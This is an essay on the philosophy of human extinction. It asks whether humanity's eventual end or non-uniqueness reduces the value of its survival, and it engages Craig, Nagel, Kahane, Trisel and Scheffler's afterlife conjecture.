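# Does humanity's non-uniqueness or eventual end bear on the value of its continued existence?

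## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Philosophers who write about human extinction ask whether the world would be better if humanity went on, and if so, why. Many of them take it for granted that an early end would be a catastrophe, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. As the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people now alive will die in any case, many of them horribly and before their time. The main thing extinction adds is that nobody survives them, and the debate is about how much that matters.

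Humanity will end one day even if it escapes every avoidable disaster, and it may not be the only intelligent life in the universe. Either point can make human survival seem less important. Whether it really is less important depends on which point we consider and on what we mean by "important".

### Impermanence, non-uniqueness and replaceability

Impermanence is the fact that humanity will end at some time, whatever anyone does. It differs from the risk of extinction in the near future, which people can reduce. For example, they can work to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that could end humanity this century. But since humanity will end eventually, people can at most choose between an earlier end and a later one.

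Non-uniqueness is the possibility that beings like us, or exact copies of us, exist elsewhere whether or not we survive. No one knows if they do. Astronomers have found that Earth-like planets are plentiful even in our own galaxy, but the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, notes that there is still no evidence of life on any of them. Each of us may have many exact copies if the universe is infinite, or if it branches as the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics describes.

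Replaceability is the possibility that if humanity ended, others would arise or move in and realise similar value in its place. People easily confuse this with non-uniqueness, since both involve other intelligent beings, but either can hold without the other. If a thousand civilisations flourish in galaxies too distant ever to reach ours, humanity is not unique, but its part of the universe would stay empty if it died out. Humanity could also be unique but replaceable, if it is alone now but another animal would evolve high intelligence within fifty million years of our extinction.

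The distinction matters to anyone deciding how hard to work against extinction. Distant civilisations exist whatever happens on Earth, so if we simply add up the good in each outcome, theirs cancels out. A replacement would exist only if humanity died out, so it would make up for some of the loss. Kahane warns against confusing replaceability with the weaker claim that beings as good as us, or better, *could* have emerged instead of us. That claim is probably true, but it gives no reason to think that anyone would replace us if we died out now.

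### Why scientists expect an end

The Sun brightens as it ages because fusion makes its core denser, and a denser core burns faster. It will be about 20% brighter in 2 billion years, according to the figures used in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026). The extra heat may kill land plants directly. It may also starve them of carbon dioxide, because rain wears down rock faster in a warmer climate, and that process removes the gas from the air.

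Most earlier studies estimated that life on land would last about another billion years. A newer model raised the figure to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion, and Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, tested the effect of two processes the model had left out. The new estimate mostly held up, though an unusually strong chemical reaction between seawater and the rock of the ocean floor could shorten it by about 300 million years. Using a more detailed climate model, Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate a maximum of about 1.8 billion years, though the plants left in the last part of that period might be those, such as cacti, that need very little carbon dioxide. Earth may also be losing its oceans by then; estimates of when that loss will begin range from 1.1 to 2.2 billion years from now. In about 5 billion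 years the Sun will swell into a red giant and, on most projections, swallow the Earth.

None of this has to end humanity, since people might find ways to shield the planet or leave it. Leaving would give them far more time. *A Dying Universe*, by the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin, divides the far future into eras. Ordinary stars supply most of the universe's energy until roughly 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) years from now. Then come eras of burnt-out stellar remnants and of black holes, the last of which evaporate by about 10<sup>100</sup> years, leaving extremely thin radiation. This fits the standard forecast that space will expand for ever, faster and faster, which *The Expanding Universe* (2025), a chapter of the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, calls the Big Freeze.

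Cosmologists are less sure of that forecast than they were. A survey of almost 50 million galaxies by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has found signs that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is weakening. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but that the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted its result. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). If dark energy faded far enough, gravity could pull everything back together in a Big Crunch. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) presents a model in which this happens about 20 billion years from now, but Schilling calls a crunch a remote possibility.

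Whether the universe ends in a freeze or a crunch hardly matters to the question of value, since both look fatal and philosophers of extinction generally treat impermanence as settled. But humanity could still last much longer than it has so far. *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 300,000 years, and plants could last for another six thousand times that long.

### Three questions about value

Has human life so far had value? Would its continuation add value? How much does its continuation matter compared with everything else? It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

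Mogensen sets aside the question about the past from the start. He compares only histories that are identical up to now and differ in whether humanity dies out by some later date. Arthur Schopenhauer's complaint that it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the Moon therefore addresses a different question. Someone could agree with Schopenhauer about the past and still hope that humanity continues, because they think the worst is over, or could admire the whole of history and dread what comes next.

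How much would be lost in extinction depends on what we compare it with. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone. It would be a mistake to compare this with the smallest change to the story that avoids extinction, in which the asteroid kills nearly everyone and the survivors starve within the year. Extinction would then be almost no loss, and since we could make the same comparison for any date, it could never be much of a loss. Mogensen answers with an example that the philosopher Jeff McMahan uses about individual deaths. A young person steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. If the crash had fallen just short of killing her, she might have lingered for a few weeks with terrible injuries, but nobody thinks that a few weeks are all she lost. The sensible comparison is with what would have happened without the accident, and the same goes for the asteroid. The mistake is easy to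 make when thinking about impermanence, because an end always comes, so any particular end can seem merely to bring forward something that was about to happen.

The value at issue is also impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain's good health, which is good *for* him, though one may doubt that it makes the world better. Similarly, people can have strong reasons of their own for wanting humanity to last. Toby Handfield, in a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, argues that the most important reasons for delaying the end are personal ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to eventually favour a quicker end. Even if he is wrong about that, "we want to go on" and "it would be better if we went on" are separate claims. The impartial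 claim also takes animals into account, and some writers doubt that our survival is desirable at all because of how humans treat them.

Kahane uses the word *significance* for how much humanity's continued existence matters. A thing's significance is how much attention and concern it deserves, given everything else of value under consideration. Something valuable can still have very little significance.

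### Final, intrinsic and extrinsic value

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and not for what it leads to. Money lacks final value because it is good only for what it buys. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* identifies final value by asking why something is good until no further reason can be given. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and their being pleased is good for its own sake.

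Intrinsic value is final value that depends only on the thing's own properties, not on its surroundings. The usual negative example is pain. Kahane argues that if pain is bad because of how it feels, a given pain is exactly as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good.

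Extrinsic value depends on a thing's relations to other things. Kahane's example is the remains of an antique statue, which are more precious if few others like them exist, and more precious still if there are none. If the others were destroyed, these remains would become more valuable without any change in the marble itself.

Philosophers long assumed that whatever is valuable for its own sake must be valuable because of what it is like in itself. Christine Korsgaard challenged this in 1983, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, improved on her case with examples such as an original painting and a dress that once belonged to Princess Diana. An obvious objection is that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how an admirer *came* to value the dress, even if she does not value it as a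 useful object. That seems right about admirers, but it leaves open whether they are right to value dresses in this way, and whether humanity is at all like such objects.

If humanity's value is wholly intrinsic, the value of a life or a discovery doesn't depend on how soon the species dies out afterwards or on how many other species are making discoveries. Moore held that things exactly alike have the same intrinsic value, so on his view an exact copy of humanity would be worth as much as the original, but it wouldn't make the original less valuable. If some of humanity's value is extrinsic and depends on its being rare, the existence of other civilisations could lower it. Either way, the value of what humanity has already done doesn't determine how much would be lost if it did nothing more.

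### Individual lives and humanity as a whole

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Most theories measure welfare on a scale with a zero point. A life above zero is worth living, because the good in it outweighs the bad for that person, and a life below zero is not.

One way to value the future is to consider only such lives. On this view, "humanity" just refers to a great many individuals, and its survival matters because of how things go for them. The alternative is to value the collective itself. When the last speaker of a language dies, for example, people may mourn the language as well as the speaker. Johann Frick draws this contrast in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), where he says we might have reason to sustain humanity to maximize the number of happy lives, or because humanity has final value. According to Fanciullo's summary, Frick groups humanity with natural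 wonders, great works of art and cultures, and thinks that valuing such things properly includes being disposed to see that they survive.

It is still rather unclear what this collective is. The paper *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people, when pressed, mean something closer to a corporate body that outlasts its members, rather than simply all the humans now living. People also disagree about what would count as its survival.

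Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its central question is whether adding lives worth living makes a world better, and no theory is generally accepted.

Kahane quotes both the novelist Joseph Conrad and the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig expressing the thought that a doomed species makes no lasting difference. Samuel Scheffler is the chief defender of the idea that what people do now depends on there being people later. Mogensen counts Derek Parfit and Toby Ord among those who have appealed to the number of flourishing lives to come, and G. A. Cohen and Frick among those who want to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value.

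| Position | An eventual end | Other civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| A doomed species makes no lasting difference | Robs human existence of ultimate importance, whenever it comes | Presumably no help, since they are doomed too |
| Present activities need a human future | Damaging if near; much less clearly so if very distant | Little comfort, unless they could carry on human projects |
| Each life worth living adds value (the total view) | Cancels nothing already achieved; a later end is better if the extra lives are good overall | Add value of their own and subtract none from ours; a replacement would reduce the loss |
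| Creating happy people is no reason to create them, though misery is a reason against (the asymmetry) | The happy lives it prevents are no loss in themselves | Make no difference to that verdict |
| A world is better the higher its average welfare (the average view) | A later end is better only if the extra lives raise the average | Count towards the average, and so can reverse the verdict on ours |
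| Humanity has final value as a whole | The loss of something precious, which was still worth having | Lower its value if that rests on rarity; otherwise leave it as it was |

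## The argument that nothing humanity does matters if it must end

Some writers hold that because humanity must end, nothing it does matters. If they are right, impermanence removes all the value of humanity's continued existence, and extinction next week would be no worse than extinction in a billion years.

The novelist Leo Tolstoy describes the despair behind this thought in *A Confession*. He was not yet fifty, famous and healthy, with a family he loved and a growing estate, but he could no longer see a reason to do anything. Sooner or later he would be dead and whatever he had done would be forgotten. "Why, then, do anything?" he asked. He compares himself to a traveller in an Eastern fable who escapes a wild beast by jumping into a dry well and finds a dragon at the bottom. The traveller clings to a bush growing from the wall and licks honey from its leaves while two mice gnaw through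 the branch. For Tolstoy, the honey was his family and his writing, and he could no longer enjoy them once he had faced the fact that he would die.

The dragon stands for his own death and the deaths of his family, not the end of humanity. A friend might have tried to console him by saying that children and books outlive the people who make them. Brooke Alan Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, quotes the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought that death wins only when the last of an organism's offspring dies. But if humanity is impermanent, the last of everyone's offspring will eventually die.

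Joseph Conrad had this larger end in mind, at a time when popular science books described how the Sun would run down and leave a dead Earth. In an 1898 letter quoted by Kahane, he wrote that the fate of a humanity condemned to perish is "not worth troubling about". He added that anyone who believes in improvement must weep, because "the attained perfection must end in cold, darkness and silence". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since weeping over the end of perfection makes sense only if humanity's fate is worth troubling about and perfection was worth attaining.

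In *The Absurdity of Life Without God*, William Lane Craig calls mankind "a doomed race in a dying universe" and argues that because the human race will cease to exist, it makes no ultimate difference whether it ever did. He allows that a person's life can have *relative* significance by influencing other people or the course of history. But if those people and that history also come to nothing, he sees no *ultimate* significance in having influenced them. He applies this to the doctor who relieves pain and the diplomat who secures peace. He also endorses Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that several hours or several years make no difference once you have lost eternity. Sartre was writing about individuals, but if the remark holds for a species too, another billion years of humanity would be worth no more than a few more hours.

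Craig believes in God and an afterlife, so he doesn't think we are in this position. He is describing what follows if neither exists. According to Biola University's *Why Depress People*, he hopes the argument will move people to investigate whether God exists, but doesn't offer it as proof.

Bertrand Russell accepted the same forecast without drawing Craig's conclusion. In 1903 he wrote that everything humans have achieved must end up "beneath the debris of a universe in ruins", and that this was so nearly certain that no philosophy denying it could stand. Kahane reports that Russell thought we must therefore build our lives on a foundation of "unyielding despair". Trisel points out that Russell did not conclude that living is pointless. The two accounts are consistent, since Russell still thought we should build our lives. His position suggests that the forecast alone does not show that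 nothing matters.

### The missing premise

Set out in steps, the argument needs something that Craig leaves unstated:

1. Humanity will come to an end.
2. In time, all its works and effects will vanish too, and the universe will finish in the same condition as if humanity had never existed.
3. Something matters only if it lasts for ever or has an effect that lasts for ever.
4. Therefore nothing humanity does matters, and neither does the fact that it existed.

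The first two steps are roughly what physicists expect, and nearly everyone in this debate grants them. The third is the hidden premise, and writers who worry about impermanence rely on different halves of it. Tolstoy wanted something of himself to last. Others want to have a lasting effect. Kahane quotes Susan Wolf on our inability to leave "a mark that will last forever", and Nicholas Rescher's remark that nothing we do makes any substantial difference in the long run.

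The hidden premise is easy to miss because "makes no ultimate difference" has two meanings. It can mean that humanity doesn't change how the universe ends up, which is probably true, or that humanity has no real importance. Anyone who confuses the two will feel that physics proves human life worthless, when the physics is only about the final state of matter and radiation.

### Nagel's reply and Craig's answer to it

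Thomas Nagel's essay "The Absurd" (1971), reprinted in his collection *Mortal Questions* (2012), contains the best-known reply. People often remark that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If that is true, Nagel says, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then.

In Reasonable Faith's *Is Life Absurd without God?* (2010), Craig answers a reader who had put Nagel's argument to him. He thinks Nagel uses "does not matter" sometimes to mean "is ultimately insignificant" and sometimes to mean "makes no difference". In the second sense, the two halves of Nagel's remark are not equivalent, because causes run from past to future. We expect today to affect the future, but don't expect the year one million to affect today, and Craig's complaint is that in the end today will have no effect.

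Craig is right about this. If "matter" just means "have effects", Nagel's reversal is neatly phrased but not much of an argument. But Craig's answer doesn't address Nagel's further point. If "matter" means "be important", then to know that someone's happiness or misery today will not matter in a million years, we would already have to know that it doesn't matter at all. The pessimist therefore cannot use the claim about the distant future as evidence, because it assumes the conclusion. If the claim is instead about effects, it is true, but it implies nothing about importance without the hidden premise.

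Nagel also asks how lasting longer could help. If a life of seventy years is absurd, he says, the same life would be infinitely absurd if it lasted through eternity. Craig agrees that duration isn't enough. He retells a science-fiction story about an astronaut marooned on a barren rock with a vial of poison and a vial of immortality potion. The astronaut means to drink the poison but drinks the potion by mistake, and is left with an endless, meaningless life. Craig thinks immortality is necessary for ultimate meaning but not sufficient, because God is necessary too, and he accuses Nagel of confusing necessary and sufficient conditions.

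This answer is logically fair. A car won't go without petrol, even though petrol alone isn't enough to make it go. But we can explain what petrol contributes, and we can check that it's necessary by emptying the tank. Craig needs a comparable reason to think that endless duration is necessary, given that he agrees it contributes nothing by itself. We can check his claim by looking for something brief that plainly matters, and there seem to be plenty of examples. Nagel's include taking aspirin for a headache, going to see the work of a painter one admires, and stopping a child from putting his hand on a hot stove. None of these needs a further justification, let alone an endless one.

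Nagel adds that if every reason needed another, no chain of reasons could ever be complete, however long humanity lasted. Craig replies that his view doesn't require an endless chain, because the chain stops at God, who is good in himself. But he thereby concedes that something can be worth having for its own sake. The remaining dispute is about which things are, and it isn't clear why the child's unburnt hand should not be one of them.

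Craig excludes it because he thinks objective moral values require God, not because the universe will end. Discussing the Second World War, he grants that it will always be true that the Third Reich lost, but asks why that matters if everything ends in the same cold, featureless state. He then warns the reader not to answer that it mattered because good triumphed over evil, since that would assume that there are objective moral values without God. The argument depends entirely on that warning. If there are no such values without God, a godless humanity that lasted for ever would have none either, so its ending takes nothing away. If there are such values, the defeat of the Third Reich mattered even though its effects will fade. Impermanence does not decide the matter in either case. Kahane makes a similar point about size: if a purely natural universe could not contain objective value, it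 would have none even if it were as small as a matchbox.

The philosopher Robert Klee defends the pessimist in a different way in "Human Expunction" (2017). Nagel had treated the disappearance of the human species as a metaphor for our ability to look at our lives from outside. Klee objects that the laws of physics guarantee that it will actually happen. He calls it "expunction" rather than extinction because no trace will remain. The dinosaurs left bones, but in the end everything human, and everything else that life on Earth has produced, will be gone. Klee describes the physical processes in some detail so that philosophers can't dismiss the prospect as speculation. He also rejects attempts to escape it by appealing to mystical cosmology or to anthropic principles, which connect the nature of the universe with the existence of observers.

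Klee's point strengthens the steps of the argument that were already strong. If he is right, nobody should take comfort in the idea that some later species will dig up our cities and admire them. But Nagel's main reply never depended on anything surviving. He argued that a fact about the distant future can't show that a person's happiness or misery today is unimportant, and this applies equally to complete and partial disappearance. Klee gives a useful reason to think the disappearance would be complete, but he would need a separate argument to show that only permanent things have value.

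### Value that has already been realised

Alvy, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, is depressed because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother asks what business that is of his. Kahane thinks a better reply is that how long humanity lasts can't change the intrinsic value it has already realised, or that of what people are doing today. This follows because intrinsic value, by definition, depends only on the thing itself and not on what comes afterwards.

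A pessimist could answer that the value of human life isn't intrinsic, since some things do seem to gain or lose value through what comes after them. Years of training, for example, may seem less worthwhile if the athlete never gets to compete. Kahane accepts that something's final value could in principle depend on anything, but he regards this as an uninteresting logical possibility until someone explains why a particular fact should reduce a particular value. He also points out that the clearest cases, such as the badness of pain, don't depend on later events in this way. Someone's agony seems bad even if humanity will eventually end. If pain can be bad despite being brief, then presumably brief relief can also be good.

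Perhaps the worry is instead about significance, meaning how much attention human life deserves. People imagine looking back from the end of time and seeing only darkness. Kahane warns against taking this sort of picture literally. Considering things from a cosmic standpoint means taking everything into account, not looking from very far away, so it doesn't involve knowing less than we do now about what people feel. He is talking mainly about distance in space, but the same goes for time. Someone who took all of history into account would include our century as well as the dark ones, and would have no reason to judge the whole by its last moment.

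Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, partly defends the demand for a lasting effect. He argues that people who feel cosmically insignificant are troubled by their lack of causal power. We can't control stars or galaxies, and once we are gone the universe will continue as though nothing had happened. Hughes accepts this but denies that it is a reason for despair, because power is valuable only as a means. The things people care about most, such as friendship, knowledge, justice and art, hardly depend on controlling a vast and mostly irrelevant universe. Kahane gives the example of a supernova, which has enormous effects but no significance if it makes no difference to anything of value.

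Craig's own view may not meet the demand either. Betenson notes in *Fairness and Futility* that Craig wants God to guarantee ultimate justice. If God does, Betenson argues, our actions are causally irrelevant, and life is futile by a slightly amended version of Craig's standard if God *does* exist. Craig could reply that each person's free choices settle that person's eternal destiny, and so have everlasting effects. That would explain why my choices matter for me, but it does less to show why the work of the doctor and the diplomat matters, since their patients and countrymen would get perfect justice with or without their help.

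### Events that cannot be undone, and standards that cannot be met

Trisel has two replies to the pessimist. One of them answers the philosopher Charles Hartshorne, who wrote that if humanity is not immortal, a time will come when all our achievements are "exactly as if they had never been". Trisel says this confuses achievements with things. A cathedral is a thing, and it will crumble. *Building* the cathedral is an event, and nothing can reverse an event that has happened. It will always be true that people built it. (The same holds for our crimes, as Trisel admits.)

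This is a good answer to what Hartshorne literally wrote. A universe in which humanity has come and gone has a different history from one in which it never appeared, even if the two end up looking the same. But the answer is weaker as a defence of the value of our achievements. Craig told the reader who raised a similar point that a fact doesn't become important by being permanent, and he seems to be right. It will always be true that somebody had toast for breakfast on a particular Tuesday. Trisel offers the thought mainly as consolation for people who want their works to last for ever. Those who don't accept the hidden premise don't need it, because they think building the cathedral didn't have to last in any form to be worthwhile.

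In his other reply, which is the better of the two, Trisel challenges the hidden premise that efforts should be judged by how long their results last. He suspects that people often adopt this standard without noticing. "If my works will be destroyed, my efforts will have been futile" may sound reasonable, but since everything is destroyed eventually, it implies that an effort is futile unless its results last for ever. Trisel hopes that people will find this demand unreasonable once they see it stated that way. He also thinks that those who connect lasting with importance usually have the connection backwards. A great book survives for centuries because people find it important and look after it.

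His most effective example is about a girl who has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain. Her father learns that the human race will perish in two weeks, and says that helping her is pointless since everyone will soon be dead. The people around him would look at him with disgust and pull her out. By their ordinary standard, helping her is worthwhile if it will relieve her suffering, and the approaching end of the world doesn't affect whether it will. The father is only applying the hidden premise, and if he is wrong with two weeks to go, he would be just as wrong with two billion years to go.

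Some of what Trisel builds on this is less convincing. He doesn't believe in objective standards of significance, and thinks that we choose our standards according to our desires and goals. A pessimist might then reply that permanence is the standard he has chosen. Trisel's main objection to this choice is that nobody can meet the standard. But a standard can be correct even if nobody can meet it. Probably nobody gets through life without ever treating anyone unfairly, and that is no reason to think better of unfairness. The example of the well gives a stronger objection, that the demand for permanence leads to the wrong answer in a case where almost everyone is sure of the right one. This objection doesn't depend on where standards come from.

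Trisel's diagnosis of Tolstoy is also only partly convincing. On his account, Tolstoy used to judge his life by whether he and the world were making progress, and then, without realising it, began to require that his works be remembered for ever as well. Tolstoy's complaint that people will forget his deeds supports this, since it would make little sense if progress were all he wanted. But by his own account, Tolstoy had begun to doubt the old standard years earlier, when he saw an execution in Paris and when his brother died slowly and painfully while still young. He came to think that "live in conformity with progress" had never been an answer. It was like being asked which way to steer a drifting boat and replying that the current was carrying it somewhere. So someone could be in Tolstoy's state of mind without having made the mistake Trisel describes.

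### The aims that an end does defeat

The end of humanity would still defeat some human aims. Someone who wants people to remember her for ever will fail, whatever has intrinsic value. Trisel compares this to wanting to jump to the moon. Nobody is distressed at being unable to do that, and he thinks we should treat everlasting fame in the same way. That seems a little too dismissive. People grieve over things that nobody could have prevented, including the deaths of their parents in old age. A person may reasonably be sad that nothing she loves will last, but she can't reasonably conclude that it was worthless while it did.

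Many aims that reach beyond a lifetime are more modest, and whether humanity's end defeats them depends on when it comes. William Faulkner said that a writer wants to leave a scratch on the wall of oblivion that somebody will see a hundred or a thousand years later. Humanity's end would prevent that if it came in six months, but not if it came in a billion years. Trisel also considers a team of medical researchers who know they will die before finishing a vaccine. If they thought nobody would carry on their work, they might well conclude that their efforts had been wasted. Scheffler builds on cases like this, in which the end is close. They don't support Craig, who holds that the end is equally ruinous however distant it is.

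Other values can remain when an aim fails in this way. The researchers may still have enjoyed the work, taught their students well and been good company in the laboratory. Trisel complains that people who call life empty without future generations forget how much of it, such as spending time with family and friends or enjoying beautiful things, has little to do with long-term goals.

Kahane and Trisel both reject the claim that an eventual end makes everything pointless, but they disagree about whether humanity's survival matters. Kahane assumes that it will be better if we exist for longer. Trisel concludes that once we stop judging our efforts by how long their results last, it will not matter whether humanity endures for a long time. This doesn't follow. Even if the length of the future is irrelevant to the worth of what we do, it may still be very important because the people who would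 live in it might have good lives of their own.

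## The argument that our activities need a human future

Humanity's survival might also matter because of what people are doing now. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that many of our activities are worthwhile partly because other people will be alive after we are dead. Unlike Craig, he thinks these activities need only a fairly long human future, not an endless one. He also thinks we would discover how much they depend on that future if we learned that humanity was about to end.

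He calls the survival of other people after one's own death the *collective afterlife*. He doesn't believe in a *personal* afterlife, in which the dead themselves live on, and his claims about how "we" would react are mainly about people who don't believe in it either. The lectures appear in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), along with replies by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt and others.

### Two ways for humanity to end

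In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you will live to a normal age, but you know that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in much of what they now do, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives.

Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, so today's researchers would probably run out of time. Even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only for a short while, and most of a cure's value lies in helping many people over a long period. Similar reasoning applies to making buildings safer in earthquakes and to much political reform. People would presumably also be less keen to have children who would die within thirty days of their parents. Scheffler is less sure about novelists, historians and theoretical physicists, whose work may have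 no practical aim but who usually have some audience in mind.

Scheffler accepts the seemingly obvious point that people give up on goals they can't reach. He finds it surprising that their work depends on the survival of other people, most of them strangers, in a way that it doesn't depend on their own. Cancer researchers go to work cheerfully enough knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure, but they would stop if they learned that everyone else would die too.

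The asteroid would also kill your children and friends, which is horrifying whatever happens to the rest of humanity. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live to a normal age, so if we would be dismayed in that world as well, it can't be because people we love would die early. Personal attachments could still explain some of the dismay, though, because nations and traditions would die out sooner than their members had hoped. Scheffler accepts that many people would grieve for them.

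James imagines a listless society in which even sex has lost its appeal, so the government opens pornography shops to keep up people's interest in case fertility returns. Her main character, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but rarely does. Scheffler finds this plausible in outline. A novel is weak evidence, and Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, notes that James herself gives another reason for part of the breakdown: people hoard goods because they will have no younger generation to look after them. Scheffler addresses this sort of worry by asking us to suppose that robots will take good care of the last old people, and says he finds it incredible that everyone would then face the end of humanity calmly.

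He predicts that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them and stop caring about them. He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*. It doesn't cover all activities, so it could be right even if James is wrong about the food and wine.

### From what people would feel to what is true

Even if the conjecture is right, it is about people's reactions. Scheffler distinguishes three claims about how the things that matter to us might depend on the collective afterlife:

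- The *attitudinal* dependency thesis: they matter to us only as long as we are confident that humanity will outlive us.
- The *evaluative* dependency thesis: they are valuable only if humanity will in fact outlive us.
- The *justificatory* dependency thesis: we are justified in attaching importance to them only if humanity will in fact outlive us.

None of these is about literally everything that matters to us, since Scheffler allows exceptions.

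The attitudinal and evaluative theses have different implications when people are wrong about the future. Suppose that a drug could make everyone in the infertile world believe that humanity will go on, so that their activities seemed worthwhile to them again. Scheffler thinks that we would still much prefer a real future to the drug, because people who took it would be mistaken to attach importance to what they were doing. Or suppose that an asteroid that will wipe out humanity is on its way and nobody has noticed. The attitudinal thesis implies no change until people find out, but if the evaluative thesis is true, many of the things they are doing today are already worth less than they think.

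The conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It supports the other two indirectly, as evidence that we tacitly *accept* them. If people would lose interest in their work on learning that humanity will end, they presumably believe that the work is no longer worth doing. That belief could be false, as Scheffler says. Whether it is false matters a good deal for the value of humanity's survival. If the attitudinal thesis is true and the evaluative thesis is false, the last generation would be badly demoralized by the news of extinction, but extinction itself would not reduce the value of what people had been doing.

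Scheffler thinks it would be implausible to say that cancer research keeps its full value and that the researchers have failed to notice. He says the same of projects to sustain a particular community or tradition. He is unsure about other cases. He imagines a historian in the infertile world who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. One could say that the research is as worthwhile as ever, but Scheffler is tempted to say that the historian has discovered that his work was valuable partly because of its place in a continuing human history. Which view is right seems to depend on why we thought such research was good. If it was good because it helps us understand the past, the historian can still gain that understanding.

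Scheffler also allows several exceptions. Relief from severe pain would still matter in an infertile world, so he would presumably side with the people who pull the girl out of the well in Trisel's example. Friendship would still matter too, perhaps more than before, though friends who had lost interest in everything else might have less to share. Games are another exception. Someone who wants to put hotels on her Monopoly properties knows that this has no importance outside the game, so the end of humanity can't make it less important. Scheffler adds that she might stop wanting to play if part of the pleasure was a rest from things that really matter. Finally, the collective afterlife itself would still matter to people who knew they wouldn't have one, which is why they would be so upset.

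Pain and friendship account for much of what makes lives go badly or well, so anyone who accepts that they would still matter in the last days of humanity can hardly think that nothing would. Yet Scheffler also writes that, unless humanity has a future, "the very idea that things matter" loses its secure place in our thinking. This is much stronger than the claim that many activities would lose some of their value, and the most serious objections to his argument are objections to the stronger claim.

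### Humanity's survival compared with our own

Scheffler observes that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and that we don't treat this as a catastrophe. We would treat universal infertility as one, even though it wouldn't shorten anyone's life and would only prevent new people from coming into existence. He concludes that in certain respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

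The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review, thinks this confuses caring about something with needing it as a background condition. The Big Bang was necessary for everything we value, but it would be absurd to say that it matters more to us than our friends do. Scheffler had considered a similar point about oxygen. He answered that humanity's survival also matters to us in its own right, and that humanity's imminent end would strike us as a *reason* to care less about other things, whereas a lack of oxygen would merely stop us caring. This distinguishes humanity's survival from oxygen, but it doesn't show that we care more about humanity's survival than about our friends.

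The comparison also seems unfair. We have always known that we will die, and Altshuler argues in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that we choose our projects accordingly. A fairer test would involve immortal beings who suddenly learn that they are mortal, and their projects might well collapse too. Hiller makes a related point with a traveller who takes apples and oranges into the desert instead of water. If she loses the apples, she can survive on the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges, she will die. It doesn't follow that oranges are more valuable than apples, because she could have lost them in the other order. People in the infertile world are in her position after the second loss, since they were never going to live indefinitely and now nobody will live after them either.

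These objections seem right, but Scheffler can give up the comparison without losing much. His main point is that people depend on future generations more than they realise, and don't notice because they take humanity's survival for granted. That could be true even if they care far more about their own children.

### Alvy Singer's homework

Since humanity will end some day, Scheffler has to explain why a distant end doesn't demoralise us if a near one would. His example is Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who has stopped doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. The scene is funny because the end is so remote, but Scheffler thinks that if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's own death, he might be right to wonder about his homework.

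Scheffler treats it as a plain fact that the timing of humanity's end matters to us. To keep our equanimity, he says, we need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after we die, but not forever. He is not sure that we have a *reason* for drawing the line there. He guesses that we don't know how to think about billions of years, because we judge what matters on a much smaller scale, and that we get confused when we try to combine the two scales.

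This plausibly explains why people don't worry, but it's an awkward explanation for Scheffler to give. If we avoid despair only because we can't take in the distant future, then perhaps Alvy has taken it in and the rest of us haven't. Altshuler's account in *The Significance of Future Generations* (2020) has a similar weakness. He says that we can't be sure the physicists' forecast is right, and that our abstract belief in an eventual end is faint compared with our everyday confidence that life will go on, but a faint belief can still be true.

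Susan Wolf uses the same comparison to cast doubt on Scheffler's conclusion. Nearly everyone agrees that Alvy should do his homework. If he is wrong to lose heart because humanity will end in billions of years, perhaps people in the infertile world would be wrong to lose heart because it will end in fifty. Hiller reports her view that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present lives, which would motivate them to live well. According to Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, she also expects a new sense of solidarity, since people would recognise that they were all in this together.

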